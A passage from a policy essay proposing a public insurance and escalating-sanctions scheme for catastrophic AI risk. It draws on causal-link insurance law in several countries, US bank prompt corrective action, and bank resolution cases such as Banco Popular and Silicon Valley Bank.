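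The test works less well for conditions that only separate riskier customers from safer ones. If a 19-year-old crashes a car that the policy reserved for older drivers, nobody can say whether his age caused the crash. The New Zealand Law Commission complained in 1998 that an owner could insure a car for domestic use, use it commercially and still be paid for flood damage. The Act's 2024 replacement therefore exempts from the test limits on a driver's or pilot's age and experience, on the area of cover and on commercial use, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Contracts of Insurance Bill*. The 1977 test applies until the new law takes effect on November 15, 2027, according to *Insurance contract law review*, a page from the country's business ministry, MBIE.

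A limit on the number of people who may use an AI model would raise the same problem. More users mean more risk, but an investigator could rarely show that a particular disaster happened because the developer had exceeded the limit.

Under section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984, as published by the Australian Government (2021), an insurer can refuse a claim if the breach could reasonably be regarded as capable of causing or contributing to the loss. It must still pay for any part of the loss that the policyholder proves the breach did not cause. If the breach could not have contributed to the loss, the insurer must pay the claim but can deduct an amount for any disadvantage the breach caused it. The insurer also cannot refuse a claim because of a breach that was necessary to protect someone's safety.

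In 2014, the High Court of Australia applied section 54 to a missed safety test. Highway Hauliers ran lorries with two trailers and insured them with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The policy gave no cover unless the driver had scored at least 36 on a psychological test of attitudes to safety. Two lorries crashed, in June 2004 and April 2005, and neither driver had taken the test.

The insurers conceded that the missing tests could not have contributed to the crashes and had not harmed their interests. They argued that section 54 did not apply because the policy had never covered untested drivers. Five judges of the High Court of Australia rejected this argument in *Maxwell v Highway Hauliers Pty Ltd* (2014). Section 54 applies in the same way whether an insurer writes a safety requirement as a duty, a warranty, an exclusion or a definition of what the policy covers. In Australia, therefore,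 an insurer that covered only "models that have passed an outside evaluation" could not use that wording to avoid the causal test.

### Britain's test of increased risk

The UK did not adopt a causal test, because the insurance market objected. Merkin, a law professor who advised the New Zealand government on its reform, describes the British law as an attempt, without mentioning causation, to stop insurers from relying on irrelevant terms.

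Section 10 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* suspends cover while a policyholder is in breach of a warranty and restores it once the policyholder has remedied the breach. The developer that switched off a safeguard in March would have cover again when it switched the safeguard back on. But the insurer still owes nothing for a later loss attributable to something that happened during the breach. If someone obtained a weapon design from the model while the safeguard was off, an attack in October using that design would not be covered.

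Section 11 applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The policyholder recovers if it shows that its non-compliance could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The explanatory notes in the UK Government's *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) give the example of a homeowner with the wrong window locks, who should still recover after a flood. According to the notes, an insurer may be able to refuse payment even if the breach did not directly cause the loss.

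Section 11 does not cover terms that define the risk as a whole, which, according to the notes, are likely to include a ban on commercial use. Whether the section applies therefore depends heavily on how a court classifies the clause, as Gurses (2018) emphasises. An insurer could argue that a requirement to evaluate every model defines the whole risk, though this kind of argument failed in Australia.

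The early case law has favoured insurers. In *MOK Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), a warranty required the policyholder to have certain pipelines inspected and certified. The policyholder had them inspected but not certified. The English High Court treated the two requirements as a single warranty, so the missing certificate gave the insurer a defence. Merkin thinks the decision was wrong even under English law, because the lack of a certificate could not have caused any loss.

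British businesses can also agree to give up these protections if the insurer makes the term clear and draws attention to it, so an insurer could put the old warranty rule back into a British AI developer's contract. New Zealand and Australia do not allow such terms.

### Germany and the United States

German law also considers the policyholder's fault. Under section 28 of the Insurance Contract Act, in force since 2008, an ordinary careless breach does not affect the payout. If the policy allows it, the insurer may refuse to pay after a deliberate breach, and may reduce the payout after a grossly negligent one in proportion to the fault. Unless it acted fraudulently, the policyholder can still recover by proving that the breach affected neither the loss nor the insurer's ability to investigate it and work out what it owed. Insurers of large commercial risks can agree different terms.

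Several American states have "contribute to the loss" statutes. In Nebraska, an insurer can rely on a breach of a warranty or condition only if the breach existed at the time of the loss and contributed to it. Wisconsin also lets the insurer rely on a breach that increased the risk at the time of the loss.

| Law | The policyholder still recovers if | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1977 | The breach did not cause or contribute to the loss | Policyholder |
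| Australia, 1984, for a breach that could have caused the loss | The breach did not cause the loss, or caused only part of it | Policyholder |
| Germany, 2008 | The breach had no effect on the loss or its investigation, and was not fraudulent | Policyholder |
| UK, 2015 | The breach could not have increased the risk of that loss | Policyholder |
| Nebraska | The breach had ended or did not contribute to the loss | Usually the insurer, which must prove the opposite |

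### Penalties that match the harm

All these reforms aim to prevent a trivial breach from costing a policyholder its entire cover. Insurers reply that they set premiums on the assumption that customers will comply, and that customers have less reason to comply if they expect a court to excuse a breach. This argument is strongest when losses are rare and their cause is hard to establish, as with AI disasters.

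The $60bn example shows the difficulty. Skipping the safeguard doubles the yearly chance of disaster from 0.5% to 1%, so if a disaster follows, the chance that the breach caused it is one half:

(1% − 0.5%) / 1% = 1/2

Suppose the state can reclaim its payment only by proving that the breach more likely than not caused the disaster. With an even chance that it did, the state recovers nothing. The developer's expected bill for skipping the safeguard is then zero, although the safeguard prevents $300m of expected harm a year. If the developer instead has to prove that the breach probably did not cause the disaster, as in New Zealand, an even chance is not enough to clear the developer. The state recovers $40bn, and the expected bill returns to $400m.

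Shifting the burden of proof helps less than it seems to. If skipping the safeguard raises the risk only from 0.5% to 0.6%, the breach accounts for one disaster in six. A court that accepted those figures would find that the breach probably did not cause the disaster, whoever bore the burden. Any breach that less than doubled the risk would therefore go unpenalized.

The British test has the opposite fault. Raising the annual risk of a loss from 0.5% to 0.6% still counts as an increase, so the state could recover the developer's full $40bn. The developer's expected bill would be $240m a year, although the breach adds only $60m a year in expected harm.

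Recourse in proportion to the chance that the breach caused the loss avoids both problems. In the original example, the state would reclaim half of the $60bn it paid, or $30bn. The developer has a 1% chance of receiving that claim each year, so its expected annual bill is $300m, which equals the added expected harm. The same holds for any loss *h* whose probability the breach raises from *p₀* to *p₁*. The claim is *h*(*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁*, and multiplying it by *p₁*, the chance that the claim arises, gives *h*(*p₁* − *p₀*), the expected harm that the breach adds.

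The next table gives the developer's expected yearly bill for skipping the safeguard, starting from a risk of 0.5%.

| Risk after the breach | Added expected harm | Any increase in risk is enough | Breach must probably have caused the loss | Recourse in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $60m | $240m | $0 | $60m |
| 1% | $300m | $400m | $0 or $400m, depending on the burden of proof | $300m |
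| 2% | $900m | $800m | $800m | $800m |

In the last row, the proportional claim would be $45bn, more than the developer has, so the match breaks down.

Proportional recourse can work even better than perfect evidence. Suppose investigators could always tell whether the safeguard would have prevented the disaster. They would blame the breach in half of the cases, and the state would then claim the full $60bn but collect only $40bn, so the developer's expected bill would be $200m. If the state instead claimed $30bn after every disaster, the developer could pay in full, and its expected bill would be $300m. The developer would also keep $10bn, so officials might be less reluctant to collect the claim. However, the state would bear $30bn of the loss, instead of the $20bn left after collecting $40bn.

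The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. The developer's experts would say the breach raised the risk by a tenth, the state's experts would say it tripled the risk, and there would be few past disasters to settle the argument. A legislature could fix a percentage for each type of breach in advance, perhaps after asking outside evaluators how much each safeguard reduces risk. The percentages would be rough, but a developer would know what a breach would cost before committing it.

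If the state discovers only half of all breaches, the expected bill under a proportional claim halves to $150m. Full recourse is weakened in the same way. Following the German exception for fraud, the state could partly address this by limiting its claim to $30bn for developers that reported the breach before the disaster and claiming the full amount from those that hid it.

British insurance law already applies a similar calculation to policyholders who misdescribe a risk, but not deliberately or recklessly. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the payout in proportion to the share of the higher premium that the policyholder paid. In the example, the fair premium is $300m with the safeguard and $600m without it. A developer that mistakenly reported the safeguard as working would have paid half the proper premium, so its payout would fall by half, to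 $30bn. Paying the full $60bn and then reclaiming $30bn leaves the insurer with the same net cost. Insurers can therefore take the percentages from their ordinary pricing work, although prices for AI catastrophes are guesses.

### Evaluations, safeguards and incident reports

Whether a missed evaluation contributed to a loss depends on what the evaluation would have found. Investigators can establish this more easily for AI than for road haulage, because they can run the missed test on a stored copy of the model. If the model passes, the breach probably made no difference. If it fails, the link to the disaster is strong, because the developer should have fixed the model or held it back. This works only if the developer has kept the exact version it released, so the statute could presume that a missing version would have failed.

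A developer might instead run the evaluation itself and get good results without obtaining the outside evaluator's certificate. The policyholder in *MOK Petro* lost its cover over a similar omission. Under New Zealand's test, the developer would owe nothing for the missing certificate. But outside certification exists to catch developers that misjudge their own tests, and its absence can seldom be proved to have caused a particular disaster. A fine for each uncertified release would therefore give a better incentive than recourse.

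When a developer has disabled a safeguard, the link to the loss depends largely on what kind of harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. Suppose a developer switches off a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and its coding agent later shuts down a power grid. Even under the British test, the state would have no recourse, because the missing filter could not have increased the risk of a power cut. If the disaster is instead a biological attack, investigators may be able to tell from the system's logs whether the attacker used the model and what the filter would have blocked. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and a public reinsurer could require one too.

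A late incident report may let the damage grow. Suppose the $60bn disaster unfolds over several weeks, and a prompt report would have let regulators stop it at $45bn. The delay caused $15bn of the loss, which is the natural limit of the state's claim. Under Australia's rule for partial losses, the developer would have to prove that the first $45bn would have happened anyway.

If the report arrives late but the damage is complete, the delay harms only the investigation. New Zealand's 1977 Act lets an insurer enforce a deadline for notifying claims only if the delay disadvantaged it so much that ignoring the deadline would be unfair. Australian law reduces the payout by the value of the disadvantage. Merkin describes estimates of this disadvantage as typically very speculative, because they depend on what the insurer might have found or recovered with earlier notice. For a state that needs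 the logs of a fast-moving AI system, a fixed penalty for each day of delay would be easier to apply.

### Keeping the causal test away from victims

If these tests governed the victims' claims, they would wrongly give less protection to people whose injuries were caused by the breach. Suppose two developers each disable a safeguard. In one case the missing safeguard has nothing to do with the disaster, so the insurer must pay the victims. In the other it is the reason people were hurt, so the insurer can refuse to pay.

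New Zealand's 2024 Act will still let an insurer refuse to pay victims when its customer's breach caused the loss. The Act gives victims a direct claim on the insurer of an insolvent company, but the insurer can use almost any defence it had against its customer. The exceptions mainly concern what happens after the insolvency, such as a failure to pay a later premium.

The Act also denies victims any claim on a reinsurer and leaves reinsurance out of its reforms. Merkin calls leaving reinsurance out a serious error. An insurer will have to pay despite a harmless breach or late notice, but its reinsurer can refuse to reimburse it on those grounds. If the state reinsures AI risks, a private insurer might owe billions that it had expected the state to provide. The insurer could then fail, and victims would recover only up to the guaranty funds' caps. The same rule should therefore apply to insurance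 and reinsurance.

A causal test can determine how much the state reclaims from the developer without affecting what victims receive. The state would first pay victims in full, following the motor insurance rule that a breach never counts against the victim. The court would then consider what the breach had caused.

This matters most when the developer is small. Suppose there is an even chance that a breach by a startup with $5bn in assets caused a $60bn disaster. If the state halved its payment to victims, they would receive $30bn from the state and could recover only $5bn from the startup, leaving them $25bn short. If the state instead paid them in full and then claimed $30bn from the startup, it would recover only $5bn and bear the $25bn shortfall itself.

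### Exclusions with no link to care

Private insurers are moving from setting conditions on AI coverage to excluding AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April.

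The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a particularly wide exclusion, for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. It can apply even if the policyholder broke no rule and was not careless, and an allegation in a lawsuit can be enough. Because it treats a company that evaluates every system the same as one that evaluates none, it gives neither a reason to be careful. The causal-link laws would help little. They let a policyholder recover when the excluded circumstance had nothing to do with the loss, but if an AI system caused the loss, the exclusion still applies, however careful the company was.

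CSIS contrasts this withdrawal with a small market that does attach conditions. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation of the tool, and underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before offering cover. These policies typically pay no more than $25m to $50m.

Conditions can also go wrong in cyber insurance. An insurer that relied on a false statement about security when it sold a policy can have the policy cancelled, even if the missing control did not let the attackers in. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers asked an American federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy before the court ruled.

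In an earlier dispute, the injured third parties were patients of Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, whose records had become accessible on the internet without hacking. The group's insurer, Columbia Casualty, paid the patients a $4.1m settlement and sued the hospitals in 2015 to recover the money, arguing that they had failed to maintain the security practices described in their insurance application. The court dismissed the case because the policy required the parties to try other means of resolving disputes first. The patients' settlement did not depend on the outcome of the lawsuit.

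## From 1991: bank supervisors must escalate sanctions before closing a bank

The insurers of International Control Services and Cottage Health raised their customers' security failings only after an attack or a leak. A public insurer could act earlier, before a breach of its conditions causes harm. The law has required American bank supervisors to act early since 1991, because regulators in the 1980s let insolvent savings institutions stay open while their losses grew.

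### How delay enlarged the savings-and-loan losses

The US government insures bank deposits, so it loses money when a bank fails owing more than it owns. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made mortgage loans. In the 1980s they had their own federal insurer, the FSLIC. Interest rates rose steeply at the start of the decade, and many thrifts became insolvent because they had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. Regulators responded with what economists call forbearance. Instead of closing the insolvent thrifts, they lowered their capital requirements and accepted accounting methods that made them look healthier.

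The owners of an insolvent thrift have little reason to be careful. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $10m more than its assets are worth. If the regulator closes it today, the insurer loses $10m and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, it can make an investment with an even chance of gaining $30m or losing $50m. That investment loses $10m on average, but the owners end up with $20m if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The insurer's expected loss rises from $10m to $30m.

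Figures in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, fit this pattern. Thrifts that failed in 1983 cost about 3 cents for each dollar of their assets, while those that failed in 1988 cost 48 cents. According to GAO's *Failed Financial Institutions* (1989), the 1988 failures cost an estimated $46.7bn, compared with $27.1bn for the previous eight years combined, and 350 insolvent thrifts were still operating.

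Bad property loans and a change in tax law also raised the losses, so delay explains only part of the increase. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* estimates that part, partly in answer to an argument that by 1986 it was too late to save much. Its estimate of the cost of delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989, though not in every year. Delay also reduced the profits of healthy thrifts, and keeping the losses off the FSLIC's books protected the careers of senior officials. Enough insolvent thrifts recovered to make waiting look reasonable. The paper cites a count of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982, of which 68 were solvent again by 1987, 92 had merged or closed, and 77 were still insolvent.

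Supervisors of commercial banks were hesitant too. For *Bank Supervision* (1991), GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the banks' capital did not improve or the underlying problems remained. Supervisors had a wide choice of sanctions but preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO concluded that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. It recommended a "tripwire" system that would require supervisors to act once a bank met certain conditions.

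### The five capital categories

In December 1991, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. It requires supervisors to take stricter measures as a bank's capital falls past fixed thresholds, a system called prompt corrective action. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before the deposit insurer does.

Three of the ratios in the table divide capital by risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe government bond. Common equity comes from ordinary shareholders and past profits. Tier 1 capital adds certain preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all assets, whatever their risk. The thresholds for national banks come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action*, as it stood in June 2026.

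| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
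| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet every ratio to stay in either of the top two categories. Suppose a bank has $1bn of assets and $50m of tier 1 capital, all of it tangible equity, so its leverage ratio is 5%. If it loses $15m on bad loans, the ratio falls to 3.6% and the bank is undercapitalized. Another $10m of losses takes the ratio to 2.6%, and a further $6m takes it just below 2%. The bank has then gone from the top category to the bottom by losing about 3% of its assets.

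### What supervisors must do at each step

Under the U.S. Code, even a healthy bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its total assets, and it generally cannot open a branch, buy a company or enter a new line of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

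If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, or does not produce an acceptable plan, the supervisor must take at least one measure from a list, such as making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink, give up a risky activity or replace its directors. It must require a share sale or merger, restrict dealings with affiliated companies and limit the interest paid on deposits, unless it decides that a particular measure would not help. Senior executives cannot receive a bonus or a pay rise without written approval.

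Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalized, the supervisor must normally put it into receivership, which hands control to an official who winds it up or sells it. The supervisor may take another course if it documents why that would be better and the FDIC agrees, but this decision expires after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. Receivership becomes compulsory if the bank's capital is still critically low, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level. The only exception is for a bank that meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and is certified as viable by the heads of the supervisor and the FDIC.

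The law also puts pressure on the supervisors. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50m, an inspector general must investigate why, and anyone can request the report. An AI regulator that let a developer's breaches continue could face the same kind of review.

### The parallel ladder for insurers

State insurance regulators adopted a similar system in 1993, according to the NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital*. A formula estimates how much capital an insurer needs for its risks, and the regulator compares the insurer's actual capital with a benchmark called the authorized control level. The Infinite Actuary, an exam-preparation company for actuaries, summarises the levels in the regulators' model law.

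| Capital as a share of the benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| 200% or more | Normally no action |
| 150% to 200% | The insurer submits a corrective plan |
| 100% to 150% | The regulator also examines the insurer and can order changes |
| 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator must take control |

Under one state's version of the law, published by Counsel Stack, an insurer with a ratio between 200% and 300% may also have to submit a plan if its results are deteriorating. This gives regulators an earlier warning than the level of the ratio alone would.

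Insurers' capital reports are confidential, and the NAIC does not want people to use capital ratios to rank insurers. Banks may not advertise their capital category. An AI scheme could also keep an early warning confidential, but a hospital choosing an AI system would need to know whether the developer had lost cover for new models.

### What happened after 2007

The financial crisis was the first serious test of the bank rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end, 270 had failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had returned to health. A further 25 banks, including Washington Mutual, the country's largest thrift, failed without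 first falling into any of these categories.

The median bank that failed after going through the process cost the fund 27.7% of its assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that had not. After adjusting for the banks' earlier condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

But these figures leave out banks that the rules may have kept out of trouble. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than they need, to avoid falling below the thresholds. Failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, but the economy was also growing steadily, which makes it hard to attribute the fall to the law.

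Capital is also a late signal, because a bank's loans go bad before it records the losses. GAO cites a 1995 study by Jones and King, which found that most banks at significant risk of failure in the late 1980s would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new rules. GAO built its own model using bad loans, earnings, liquidity and lending concentration as well as capital. For early 2008, the model estimated an average chance of failure within a year of 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the rules, and about 3% for healthy banks.

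The law still let supervisors choose when to act above the first threshold, and many waited even though they had often identified the problems early. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last six months.

GAO recommended adding triggers that would force action earlier. Of the 29 researchers, regulators and industry experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) proposed a ratio based on how well a bank is covered against its bad loans.

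### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have mostly gone in the opposite direction. In November 2025, federal regulators relaxed a leverage standard for the deposit-taking subsidiaries of the largest banks. These subsidiaries had needed a ratio of 6% to count as well capitalized. OCC (2025), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, sets the new standard at 3% plus an extra amount of at most 1%, and the extra amount no longer affects whether a bank counts as well capitalized. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) describes the extra amount as a buffer that should provide an early warning.

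Since July 2026, banks with less than $10bn in assets that choose a simplified test have needed a leverage ratio of 8%, down from 9%. They have four quarters, up from two, to recover from a shortfall, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026).

A rule that took effect on November 2, 2026 limits what supervisors can do before a bank's capital falls. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can call an imprudent practice "unsafe or unsound" only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to cause the insurance fund a material loss. They can issue a formal warning only for a breach of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has caused such harm or could reasonably be expected to. They can still make informal observations, which the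 bank can ignore. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their experience. They cited the 2023 bank failures, including Silicon Valley Bank's, as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

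A similar rule would be especially hard to apply to AI. If a developer skipped an evaluation, the supervisor might have to show that skipping it could be expected to cause serious harm, even though the evaluation was meant to find that out. If the law required the evaluation, the breach alone would justify a warning. The thresholds for sanctions also need protection. Congress wrote the banking sanctions into law but let the agencies set most of the ratios, so the agencies could relax the standards without a vote in Congress.

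### A ladder of sanctions for an AI developer

A public reinsurer could restrict a developer's cover in stages. The version below uses the earlier $60bn example, in which dropping the safeguard doubles the yearly chance of disaster to 1%.

| Step | What changes for the developer | Victims of models already released |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | It has 45 days to submit a plan, which its parent company must guarantee | Full cover |
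| 2. Higher premium | Its yearly premium rises from $300m to $600m | Full cover, even if the developer does not pay the premium |
| 3. Larger retention | It bears the first $10bn of any loss | Full cover, because the state pays victims first and then collects the $10bn |
| 4. No cover for new models | It may not release new models or take on new customers for old ones | Full cover |
| 5. Run-off cover only | It must withdraw its models by a fixed date | Full cover for harm from earlier releases, including harm that appears later |

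If the developer missed a deadline or failed to carry out its plan, the supervisor would have to move it to the next step. As in banking, any exception would need written reasons and a second agency's agreement, and would expire after 90 days.

The second step charges the developer for the $300m of expected harm that its breach adds each year. Because the charge is a premium paid in advance, it can influence even a developer with few assets.

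A retention is the part of a loss that the insured firm bears. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, a $10bn retention costs the developer an expected $100m a year, and restoring the safeguard would halve that. If the retention worked like an ordinary deductible, victims would have to collect the first $10bn from a developer that might be bankrupt. The state should therefore pay victims from the first dollar and require the developer to post security in advance, such as the letters of credit that reactor owners can use.

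The fourth step resembles the limits on growth and new business at an undercapitalized bank. Withdrawing cover would not be enough by itself, because if the developer released a new model anyway, the people that model harmed could claim only on the developer's $40bn. The law would also have to prohibit release without cover, and a public fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau should pay the victims of an illegal release and then reclaim the money from the developer.

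The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, because some updates repair safety faults, and blocking those would endanger the people the scheme protects. It could exempt repairs that the supervisor approves and treat any update that adds capabilities as a new model.

Run-off cover has a parallel in deposit insurance. The FDIC can end a bank's insurance for unsafe or unsound practices, but deposits already in the bank stay insured for between six months and two years, which gives depositors time to move their money. Bystanders have no similar way to protect themselves from an AI system, so their cover should last as long as the system can cause harm. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, and cover then need only continue long enough for late claims. If the developer has published the model's parameters, copies may circulate indefinitely, so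 the cover should have no end date.

Five years of run-off at a 1% yearly risk would cost an expected $3bn while the developer's income was disappearing, so the state should collect the money, or security for it, when the developer releases a model. A shrinking company may also lose the staff who maintain its safeguards, so the state would need the power to order a model switched off before the fixed date. A government might hesitate to take the last two steps against a developer it depends on, so the first three need to cost the developer enough to change its behaviour.

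### Where the comparison with bank capital breaks down

Accountants calculate a bank's capital under common rules, and auditors check the result. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons shows little about whether it might shut down a power grid, and no standard method combines the results of tests for both risks into one score.

Bank examiners face a similar problem when they rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market changes. These ratings did give warning of bank failures after 2007. But 65% of the failed banks that GAO reviewed skipped the middle rating of 3, mostly by dropping from 2 to 4 in a single quarter.

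GAO could also check its model against 295 failed banks. An AI regulator has no comparable record of disasters for setting a threshold. A threshold that is too strict makes developers spend money on unnecessary precautions and delays useful products, while one that is too lax misses the developer that causes the disaster.

Escalating sanctions work best when a firm deteriorates slowly, and even banks often fail too quickly for them. Of the 270 banks that failed after entering the process, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they entered. An AI developer might face a disaster the day after it switches off a safeguard. The statute could assign each kind of breach to a step, so that a late report would bring a warning and the release of an untested model would lead straight to step four. If a disaster happened before the state imposed a sanction, the state would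 still have recourse.

A fixed threshold also encourages firms to manipulate the measurement. In the 1980s, the looser accounting rules let thrifts report more capital without raising any money. An AI developer could train a model on the questions in its safety test. This might be harder to discover than a bank's hidden losses, because bad loans eventually leave a bank short of cash, while the model might show no sign of a problem until it caused harm. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by keeping their tests secret and changing them often. Supervisors could also use triggers that are harder to fake, such as whether the developer kept its logs and how quickly it reported an incident.

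The state could apply a capital test to the developer's ability to pay its retention. A developer with a $10bn retention and $40bn in assets that creditors can reach has a ratio of 400%. Using the insurers' levels, the state could ask for a plan if the ratio fell below 200%, and require a letter of credit for the full $10bn if it fell below 150%. Auditors could check the ratio, but it would not measure the safety of the developer's models.

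## From 2008: resolution regimes make shareholders bear losses and protect depositors

A state can credibly threaten to close a firm only if it can do so without cutting off the people who depend on it. The US government lacked that ability in September 2008. It let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and credit markets froze. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85bn to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against bad debts. Official commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182bn. AIG paid the banks in full, and its old shareholders kept about a fifth of the company.

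In 2008, governments had to choose between letting a failing firm go through a chaotic bankruptcy and rescuing it in a way that spared its creditors. Legislators then developed a third option, called resolution, in which a public authority takes control of the firm outside ordinary bankruptcy and makes its shareholders and some creditors bear the losses while its essential services continue.

### The tools that followed

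The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the United States an orderly liquidation authority for financial companies whose bankruptcy would endanger the wider system. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to use it after consulting the President. The FDIC then takes over the company and must remove the managers responsible for its failure. Shareholders receive nothing until every creditor has been paid. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the business running. If selling the company does not raise enough to repay the loan, other large financial companies must make up the difference. No administration has yet used this power.

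The European Union's equivalent is its 2014 directive on bank recovery and resolution. It lets authorities sell a failing bank, move its essential parts into a temporary "bridge" bank, separate its bad assets, or bail it in. A bail-in cancels some of the bank's debts or converts them into shares, so that its creditors supply the new capital.

Suppose a bank has assets of €100bn, financed by €90bn of deposits, €6bn of bonds and €4bn of shareholders' money. It loses €7bn, so it owes €96bn but has only €93bn of assets. The authority cancels the shares and €3bn of the bonds, and turns the other €3bn into new shares. The bank now owes its depositors €90bn and has €93bn to pay them with.

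An industry-financed fund can help, but normally only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to 8% of the bank's total liabilities, including its own capital. The fund can then contribute up to 5% of the same total. For this bank, shareholders and creditors would have to absorb €8bn before the fund could contribute up to €5bn.

This works only if a bank has enough bonds to cancel. Since 2022 an international standard has required the largest global banks to keep capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. American banks issue this debt from a parent company, so the parent can fail while the subsidiaries that hold the deposits stay open.

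### One bank, in order of loss

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that was running out of cash, was the first large test of the European rules. On June 6, 2017, the European Central Bank found that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, sold it to Santander overnight.

FROB (2017), the decision by which Spain's resolution authority carried out the sale, sets out who lost what. An independent valuer had valued the bank at minus €2bn, or minus €8.2bn in the worst case. Holders of two kinds of bond were due to bear losses after the shareholders but before depositors and other creditors. Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds are meant to absorb losses while a bank is still operating, and Tier 2 bonds to absorb them once it has failed.

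| Order | Who | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shareholders | €2,098m | The authority cancelled their shares |
| 2 | AT1 bondholders | €1,347m | Their bonds became shares, which the authority cancelled |
| 3 | Tier 2 bondholders | €684m | Their bonds became new shares, which Santander bought for €1 in total |
| 4 | Other bondholders and depositors | The rest | No loss, because the bank still owed them everything |

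Santander took over the whole business, and the bank opened as usual the next day. The Single Resolution Board's announcement (2017) emphasised that the sale had used no public money. GlobalCapital's *Children of the resolution* pointed out that Tier 2 holders did no better than AT1 holders, although their bonds had much safer terms.

Investors lost €4.1bn, less than 3% of the bank's roughly €147bn of assets. The 8% rule did not apply because the sale did not use the industry fund. Santander could absorb the remaining losses and raised about €7bn from its own shareholders to do so. Without such a buyer, the authority would have had to take almost €12bn from investors before the fund could help, including from ordinary bondholders and possibly large depositors.

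European law also guarantees that nobody will lose more in a resolution than in an ordinary insolvency. An independent expert compares the two outcomes afterwards, and the industry fund pays any difference. The Single Resolution Board (2020) decided that it owed Popular's investors nothing.

Some of those investors had bought shares in 2016 and argued that the bank's prospectus had misled them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could not sue the bank or its successor over the prospectus once the authority had cancelled their shares. The ruling makes sense for shareholders, who are supposed to lose first. But an AI law should say expressly that resolution does not extinguish the claims of people the developer has injured.

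### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes the run that followed. On March 8, 2023, the bank's parent announced a $1.8bn loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42bn the next day. By March 10 the bank faced another $100bn of withdrawal requests that it couldn't meet, and California's regulator closed it.

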